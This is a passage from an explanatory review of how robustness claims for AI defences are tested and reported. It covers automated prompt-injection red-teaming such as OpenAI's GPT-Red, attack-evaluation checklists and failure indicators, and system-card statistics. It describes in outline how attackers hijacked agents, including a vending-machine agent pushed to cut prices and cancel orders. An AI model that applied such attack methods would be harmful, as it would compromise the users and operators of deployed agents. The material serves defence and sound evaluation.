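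Most of the progress came from recombining parts of existing attacks and adjusting their settings, as in A³, and new ideas were rare. The agents did much worse when they started with only one published attack, even though they could search the internet. Two of the best agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same main idea, which suggests running several different agents may produce less variety than expected.

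These results weaken the 2020 claim, since experts had also broken most of the published defences by recombining known techniques. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants such as Claude Code worked even more like experts. They read the code of three defences against prompt injection, worked out the assumptions behind each one and wrote attacks tailored to it. This raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%.

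### GPT-Red

Developers also use automated attackers to train their own models. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published in December, describes how the company automated red-teaming of its browser agent using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for success. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published on 15 July, describes a much larger effort. GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, using about as much computing as some of its largest training runs of this kind.

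It was built partly because OpenAI's latest models had nearly perfect scores on commonly used robustness tests. On several benchmarks of indirect prompt injection, they gave the right response more than 97% of the time. Such tests can still detect that a new model is worse, but they leave little room to measure improvement.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and defenders learn together. Each scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as part of a web page or the body of an email, and which failures count as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes such a failure in a defending model, and the defenders earn a reward when they resist and finish their assigned task. A defender therefore can't do well by refusing everything, and an attack stops earning rewards once every defender has learned to resist it.

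By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model that OpenAI tried, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI also tested it on a copy of Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human attackers in 13%. The announcement does not give the number of attempts on each side, so part of the difference may come from GPT-Red making more attempts. In another test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one. It achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

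OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It reports that, on its hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a class of attacks that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

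GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000. The scenarios were new to the model, but it had trained on attacks from the same attacker, so the rate may be higher against an attacker with different habits. A low rate per attempt can also add up. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and an attacker makes n independent attempts, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

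If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.0005, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 39%. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent, and most may have no chance while a few work nearly every time. But it shows why an average over attempts can make a model look safer than it is against a persistent attacker.

### Thousands of attacks, few strategies

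An automated attacker can produce thousands of successful attacks that all exploit the same weakness. OpenAI noted in earlier work that automated red-teamers "often repeat known attack strategies". In November 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported research from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) in which agents trained on a larger collection of attacks became easier to hijack than agents trained on a smaller one.

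The team ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against an agent based on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the agent at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33.39% of the tasks and produced 4,282. The team then trained one copy of the agent on each collection of attacks and tested both copies on 40 other tasks, using three attacks that were not used to train either one. They repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with a second training method, in which the agent copies actions recorded when there was no attack.

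These are the attack success rates for whichever of the three attacks worked best on each agent:

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying | 15.0% | 20.0% |

The larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four cases. But each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 points, so two of the four differences are only one task each, and another is two tasks. Only the first row shows a large difference, 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and even that is slightly less than two standard errors, assuming the two results are independent.

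The experiment compares collections from two different tools, so it can't show that adding more attacks does harm. That would require comparing a small and a large sample from the same tool. For Llama, the two collections were almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. "Easier to hijack" means easier than the other trained agent. Zorz notes that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had succeeded on all of them against the untrained Qwen3-4B, so training probably helped in every Qwen case.

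He et al. have separate evidence that the tools reuse the same strategies. They used a language model to describe how each successful attack worked, then grouped the descriptions into a list of basic strategies. Another model rated, from 0 to 1, how fully this list explained a set of attacks from elsewhere. If a tool kept discovering new strategies, the rating should have kept rising as its collection of attacks grew. For RL-Hammer, the rating levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. For PISmith, it stopped improving after roughly the first fifth of the run.

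Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, so a tool can satisfy them by rephrasing an old attack. PIPETTE, the team's own system, instead gives the attacker an extra reward for a successful attack that the current list of strategies can't explain. Its ratings reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. This comparison favours PIPETTE because its attacker trained on a version of the same measure.

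The agents that PIPETTE trained are better evidence for the idea. Attacks that adapted over about 250 attempts per task hijacked them on at most 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 64.95% compared with 61.86%. But PIPETTE uses both a different training method and different attacks, so variety may not account for the whole improvement. These are also the designers' own tests, and outside attackers have not yet tried the system.

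GPT-Red may be less likely to repeat itself. RL-Hammer and PISmith attacked a model that never changed, so one successful strategy could keep earning rewards. GPT-Red's defenders learned during training, which should have forced it to look for new strategies. OpenAI says it did, but has not published a measure of how varied the attacks are.

### What automated testing can establish

The main argument for automated attackers is their low cost. Attacking one defence in AutoAdvExBench cost $0.51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with o1, so a conference could afford to test every defence submitted to it. Human experts have usually attacked about ten defences at a time, often after publication. Researchers could also retest old defences whenever a better agent appeared. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defence.

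A successful automated attack is easy to check, as in contests between people, provided the program attacked the right target. Carlini and colleagues warn that a success in their benchmark does not prove the original defence is broken, because they may have simplified the defence or chosen poor settings.

A failed automated attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to break 40 of the 51 real defences, and for half of those 40 it never managed to run the code. A designer who reports only that an AI agent could not break the defence gives readers almost no information. A useful report would include the agent's logs and show that the same agent could break a similar defence with a known weakness.

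*AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that adapts its prompt injections to each defence using a small number of queries. It tested ten defences and found that some still offered protection, especially system-level designs such as plan-then-execute, which limit what an injection can do. Attacks succeeded considerably more often when the user's request was vague.

Designers also start building defences to beat a fixed attacker, as they did with AutoAttack. They can train a model on its attacks without making the model robust to any others. He and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing with attacks kept out of training. *AutoDojo* lets researchers add new attacks, so the test can become harder over time. With either approach, somebody still has to look for attacks that the existing tools would miss.

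Outsiders can't check results that depend on a private attacker. OpenAI has good reason to keep GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, because criminals could otherwise use it, but this means nobody else can reproduce the 0.05% failure rate or see which kinds of attack GPT-Red neglects. By contrast, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* publishes the logs of AutoAdvExBench's agents for each defence, and *Claudini* released its attacks and code.

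OpenAI has a stronger reason to look for failures than most designers who test their own defences, because it can use each successful attack to improve the next model. But it also chooses the scenarios, decides when the attacker is good enough and selects the results to publish. OpenAI could let a government institute or another independent evaluator run GPT-Red under supervision, which would allow a check without releasing the attacker. Outsiders can already attack GPT-5.6 Sol with their own tools, and a contest such as Gray Swan's would test whether the improvement holds against people whose methods were not used in training.

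## How results are reported

Few readers of a robustness claim run an attack themselves, so most rely on what the defence's designers publish. In 2016 CleverHans's maintainers asked researchers to report only the library's version, the attack and its settings. Researchers have since developed ways to show whether an attack was strong enough, what trade-offs a defence involves, and how much of the apparent robustness comes from the defence itself.

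### The 2019 guidelines

In February 2019 Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for testing defences, with a checklist of common mistakes. They urged designers to try their hardest to break their own defences, and to give outsiders what they need to do the same.

A report on a defence begins with an exact threat model, which attackers have to respect too. If designers claim robustness only to changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.5, an attack that makes small L∞ changes may be useful research, but it doesn't refute the claim. Designers may keep a secret, as cryptographers do with keys, if they can easily replace it after a leak and attackers can't learn it from queries. Fresh random numbers for each image meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output doesn't, because an attacker can learn the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

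Carlini and colleagues also want defence designers to release their code and the exact model they tested, with a one-line command that runs the full defence on an image. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the ICLR 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them.

The guidelines treat the adaptive attack as the most important part of a defence paper. Carlini and colleagues see no reason to study attackers who don't know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner included such attackers in their 2017 study only to show how weak some detectors were. They regret not making this clear, and ask researchers not to cite the study to justify testing against them.

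The sanity checks follow from the idea that an attacker with more freedom, knowledge or time should never do worse:

| Check | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the limit on the perturbation | Accuracy falls to zero | The attack is faulty, since it could simply replace the picture |
| Raise the budget in steps | The success rate never falls | The attack is faulty |
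| Compare PGD with FGSM | PGD does better | PGD has a bad step size or another error |
| Compare white-box with black-box attacks | The white-box attack does better | The defence masks gradients |
| Try thousands of random changes | They find fewer adversarial examples | The main attack is missing some that are easy to find |
| Double the number of steps | The success rate stays the same | The attack stopped too early |
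| Fix a randomised defence's random choices | The attack succeeds | The attack has a problem besides the randomness |
| Attack the same model without the defence | The attack succeeds | Something other than the defence is blocking the attack |

PGD should do at least as well as black-box attacks on individual images as well as on average. If a black-box attack fools the model on images that PGD could not break, those images may help locate the problem with the gradients. Some published robustness figures are impossible under any attack. For example, the median L2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, so no classifier can have a median robustness of 9 or more.

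Carlini and colleagues warn that passing every check is "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass them all, and Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defences they knew, did not meet every recommendation. Researchers can also easily mark an item as done without doing what it requires. An appendix added later to *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers the checklist item by item. Under "state a precise threat model", it lists things the defence doesn't use, such as a detector or a denoiser, but gives no limit on the attacker. Under adaptive attacks, it names two standard attacks as well as one built for the model.

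### Testing the attack

The checklist relies on people to notice that something is wrong. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated part of this by monitoring the attack while it runs. Their software looks for six kinds of failure:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
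| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image move the loss by 10% or more on average | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that isn't one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss is still improving at the end | More steps, or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a simplified copy but not the real defence | Attack the whole defence |
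| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no budget | A different loss |

To detect incomplete optimisation, the software compares the progress in the last ten steps with the progress over the whole run. If B₀ is the loss at the start of a 100-step attack that tries to lower the loss, and B₉₀ and B₁₀₀ are the lowest losses found after 90 and 100 steps, then:

late progress = (B₉₀ − B₁₀₀) / (B₀ − B₁₀₀)

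If the loss starts at 10, reaches 2.4 after 90 steps and ends at 2, it falls by 0.4 after step 90, which is 5% of the total fall of 8. A result of 1% or more triggers the indicator.

The PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks returned the last image of the search, even if an earlier one had already fooled the model. Nobody had described this problem, called silent success, before. In the original attack on k-Winners-Take-All, it hid successes on 23% of the images.

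Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defences, mostly ones whose original evaluations others had already shown to be wrong. They applied the suggested fixes and also ran APGD with each of AutoAttack's two losses. These are the robust accuracies on 100 images per defence:

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, better of two losses | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
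| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| One detector from a set | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection (a detector) | 75% | 2% | 3% |

At least one indicator was active for every original attack, but none was active for PGD on an undefended network or on an adversarially trained one, which kept 48% accuracy. APGD did about as well as the repaired attacks on four defences but much worse on the other three. Two indicators stayed active for k-Winners-Take-All after the fixes. This warning was correct, because Tramèr's team had already broken a version of that defence almost completely.

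The indicators can also raise doubts that later evidence doesn't support. Pintor and colleagues tried six further models, five of them from RobustBench. APGD without a perturbation budget failed on some images for every model, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. But later attacks have hardly lowered the scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks on RobustBench. An attack that gets stuck at a huge budget may still work well at 8/255.

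RobustBench's warning flag relies on a slow black-box attack to reveal gradient masking, while these indicators need only the records of the gradient attack. However, the indicators detect only known failures, and Pintor and colleagues found no way to automate the last two fixes, which require someone to understand the defence.

### Planting a weakness

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack by planting a weakness that it should find. They compare a defence paper to a mathematical proof. A reader can reject a proof by finding a faulty step, but critics of a defence usually have to produce the adversarial examples themselves. The test lets critics show that an evaluation is faulty without first breaking the defence.

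For each test image, the evaluator makes some noisy copies well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its edge. The evaluator then replaces the network's last layer with a new one to tell the two groups apart, with the original image in the inner group. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every copy at the edge is an adversarial example for the original image, and the defence designers' attack has to find one. The other layers are unchanged, so they keep anything that made the original defence hard to attack.

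The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also measure how often random guessing succeeds with about the same number of tries. If guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to be very informative.

A detector needs two versions of the test. In one, the attack has to find a planted example that the detector misses, and in the other, one that the detector catches. The second version stops an attack from passing by ignoring the detector.

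Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether the attacks used to evaluate 13 published defences were strong enough, and the original evaluations of 11 failed. They then looked for the cause in two of these defences that nobody had yet broken. The attack on one had scored only 4% on the test because part of the network (its batch normalisation) kept changing during the attack. After they froze this part and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100% and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence used a detector, but its designers' attack had not targeted the detector. A new attack on both the detector and the classifier lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

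Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack was sound, but the designers had set it to move each image away from the model's prediction instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The planted task can't expose this error because the new classifier starts with no mistakes. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the team could not make the test harder.

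An attack can also fail the test and still break the real defence, as four of the improved attacks did. An attack that fails may have missed something, so a high robust accuracy under it deserves little trust. A pass is weaker evidence, partly because the evaluator chooses how hard to make the test. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest setting, easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, and then checking that random guessing does much worse. The designers' own attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" later failed a test of this kind.

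### Why one score can mislead

Even with a sound attack, a single score covers only one perturbation budget and one number of attack steps or queries. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues tested 16 models with 15 attacks. For each combination, they plotted one curve showing how accuracy falls as the budget grows and another showing how it falls as the attack takes more steps or queries.

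The accuracy curves of two models can cross as the perturbation budget grows. On CIFAR-10, TRADES was more accurate than Mądry's adversarial training at an L∞ budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15, so a paper could present either as more robust by choosing the budget. This crossing may not matter much, because 0.15 is nearly five times the usual budget of 8/255, and Carlini and colleagues say that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

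The choice of attack changes the order even at the usual budget. These are some of the accuracies that Dong and colleagues measured at 8/255:

| Defence | FGSM | BIM | NES | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's adversarial training | 56.0% | 48.3% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 60.9% | 56.8% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Ensemble diversity | 56.0% | 12.2% | 12.1% | 2.4% |
| Random self-ensemble | 29.0% | 23.5% | 79.7% | 48.6% |

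BIM is PGD without the random start. NES and NATTACK are black-box attacks that use the model's confidence scores. Ensemble diversity ties with adversarial training under FGSM, but under BIM ensemble diversity has about a quarter of the accuracy. Random self-ensemble, which adds noise inside the network, comes first under NES and third under BIM. The noise makes NES's gradient estimates unreliable, so the 79.7% under NES mostly reflects an attack poorly suited to the defence.

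The curve for attack strength shows how much effort an attack takes to succeed. If one model falls to zero accuracy after 10 steps and another after 100, neither is robust, but the second takes more effort to attack. That may matter when each query costs an attacker money or risks detection. It matters much less for white-box attacks because, as Carlini and colleagues note, few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

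### The same model without the defence

A robustness paper normally reports clean accuracy, but readers can't tell what the defence cost unless they know how accurate an ordinary model would have been. Bunzel added this comparison in *VanillaBench* for the 186 defended models on four RobustBench leaderboards. The gap is the robust model's clean accuracy minus the ordinary model's:

| Leaderboard | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to an ordinary model of the same or similar design |
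|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much accuracy the defence loses, because the best ordinary models often have stronger designs and more training data. It is still a rough estimate, because for 94 models Bunzel found no published accuracy for the same network and used a related network's instead. Without those models, the average CIFAR-100 gap shrinks from 17.47 to 13.96 points, though only ten models remain. The ordinary accuracies also come from many papers and training recipes.

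Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. The WideResNet-70-16 that took the CIFAR-10 record in early 2023 has a clean accuracy of 93.25% and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. Suppose the best ordinary model classifies 99.50% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack, and that all mistakes are equally costly. If q is the share of images that attackers have altered, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall when:

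93.25 · (1 − q) + 70.69 · q > 99.50 · (1 − q)

This is true when q is above about 8%. The threshold falls to about 3% with the 95.34% that Bunzel uses for an ordinary network of similar design. A bank that loses far more from a successful attack than from an ordinary error would accept a much lower threshold.

Language-model defences raise a similar problem. A company may put a filter in front of a model that already refuses many harmful requests, and a test of the whole system then credits the filter with both kinds of refusal. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated them. When the filter blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never answers, so an evaluator can count the two separately in records that already exist:

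filter's share = filter blocks / (filter blocks + model refusals)

They tested one filter with two models, using 100 requests in each setting:

| What the filter received | Filter blocks | Model refusals | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing harmful, because the request arrived in a form it can't read | 0 | All | 0% |
| The attack as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the attack | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

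A defence won't see the plain request in real use, because an attacker won't supply it. Some evaluation software supplies it anyway, because it stores only one version of each prompt and passes that to every part of the defence. One defence tested this way seemed to lower attack success by 63 points. When it received only what an attacker would send, the reduction was 3 points and not statistically significant.

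The share of harmful requests that a filter blocks doesn't measure how much harm it prevents, because the model might have refused some of those requests itself. An evaluator has to run the model without the filter to find out. When Zhang, Guan and colleagues did this, the model complied with 60% of one set of harmful requests. A filter that could read the requests lowered this to 2%, while two that could not left it at 59% and 61%.

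### Sampling error and repeated attempts

Many papers test only part of the test set to save time. If a model classifies a share p of n randomly chosen images correctly under attack, the 95% margin of error is about:

margin = 1.96 · √( p · (1 − p) / n )

At a robust accuracy of 60%, the 95% margin of error is 3.0 points with 1,000 test images and 1.0 point with 10,000. With the 100 images that Pintor and colleagues used, it is almost 10 points. That sample is large enough to show a fall from 67% to 9%, but not to rank two similar models.

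The margin of error doesn't include the error from testing a defence with a weak attack, which can be much larger. The first defence that Zimmermann and colleagues broke would have had a margin of one point on 10,000 images, but its published score was at least 59 points too high.

For language models, reported robustness also depends on the number of attempts an attacker gets. An attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 100 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A developer could accurately describe the same system as 99% robust per attempt or 37% robust against an attacker who makes 100 attempts.

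The success rate can rise more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong prompt injections. The success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, it would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The shortfall suggests that some scenarios are easy to attack while others resist nearly every attack. If attacks always worked on five of 100 scenarios and never on the rest, the success rate would be 5% however many attempts were made.

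### System cards in 2026

AI companies report such tests mainly in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. The 2026 cards differ in who attacks, how often and with which protections switched on. VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026), The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* report these figures:

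| Model and date of the figures | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Agent that controls a screen | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| | | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with |
| GPT-5.5, April | Known attacks through connected services | Single score | About 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Browser agent, adaptive attacker | Rate per attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with |
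| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding agent, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | OpenAI's indirect injections | Rate per attempt | 3.77% |

These rows don't form a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77% is an average per attempt, while Opus 5's 2.0% allows 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, 3.77% would grow to about 44% after 15. On the other hand, OpenAI's attacks may have been stronger than Gray Swan's, and the scenarios were different.

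Results depend as much on the kind of task as on the model. Opus 4.6 failed in most screen-control scenarios after 200 attack attempts, but in a restricted coding environment it withstood all 200 without safeguards. A company that published only the coding result would make the model look much more robust than if it published both.

Comparing results with and without safeguards shows how much the safeguards contribute, as in the guardrail study. For the Opus 4.8 browser agent, safeguards stopped about 98% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. For Opus 4.6 controlling a screen, they lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts by only about a quarter. The rate without safeguards is the relevant one for someone who uses the model through other software that lacks them.

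According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in four kinds of environment against an attacker that adapts to the model, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one score for known attacks. OpenAI reported that score as robustness instead of attack success. The small drop from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5 implies that the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, about 18 times as high. OpenAI later used GPT-Red on GPT-5.6, which is a much harder test. Direct and indirect attacks also need separate figures, because the updated results show that indirect injections succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones against GPT-5.6 Sol.

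Attacks on Opus 5's browser agent had a 0% success rate across 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers also don't choose scenarios at random. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) makes this point about a public test in which 6,000 attempts failed to extract secrets from an assistant based on Opus 4.6. He thinks AI companies' training has made such attacks much harder, but he still advises against any system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage.

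### Reading a robustness claim

Someone who can't rerun the tests can still ask:

- What was the attacker allowed to change and know?
- Did anyone design an attack for the finished defence, and was that person independent of the designers?
- Does accuracy fall to zero when the budget has no limit, and does any weaker attack do better than the main one?
- Can the same attack find a weakness that someone has planted?
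- Is the figure a rate per attempt, per image or per scenario, and how many attempts did the attacker have?
- How does the same model perform without the defence, both under attack and on ordinary inputs?
- How many images or scenarios did the test include, and who chose them?
- Can outsiders get the model, the code and the successful attacks?
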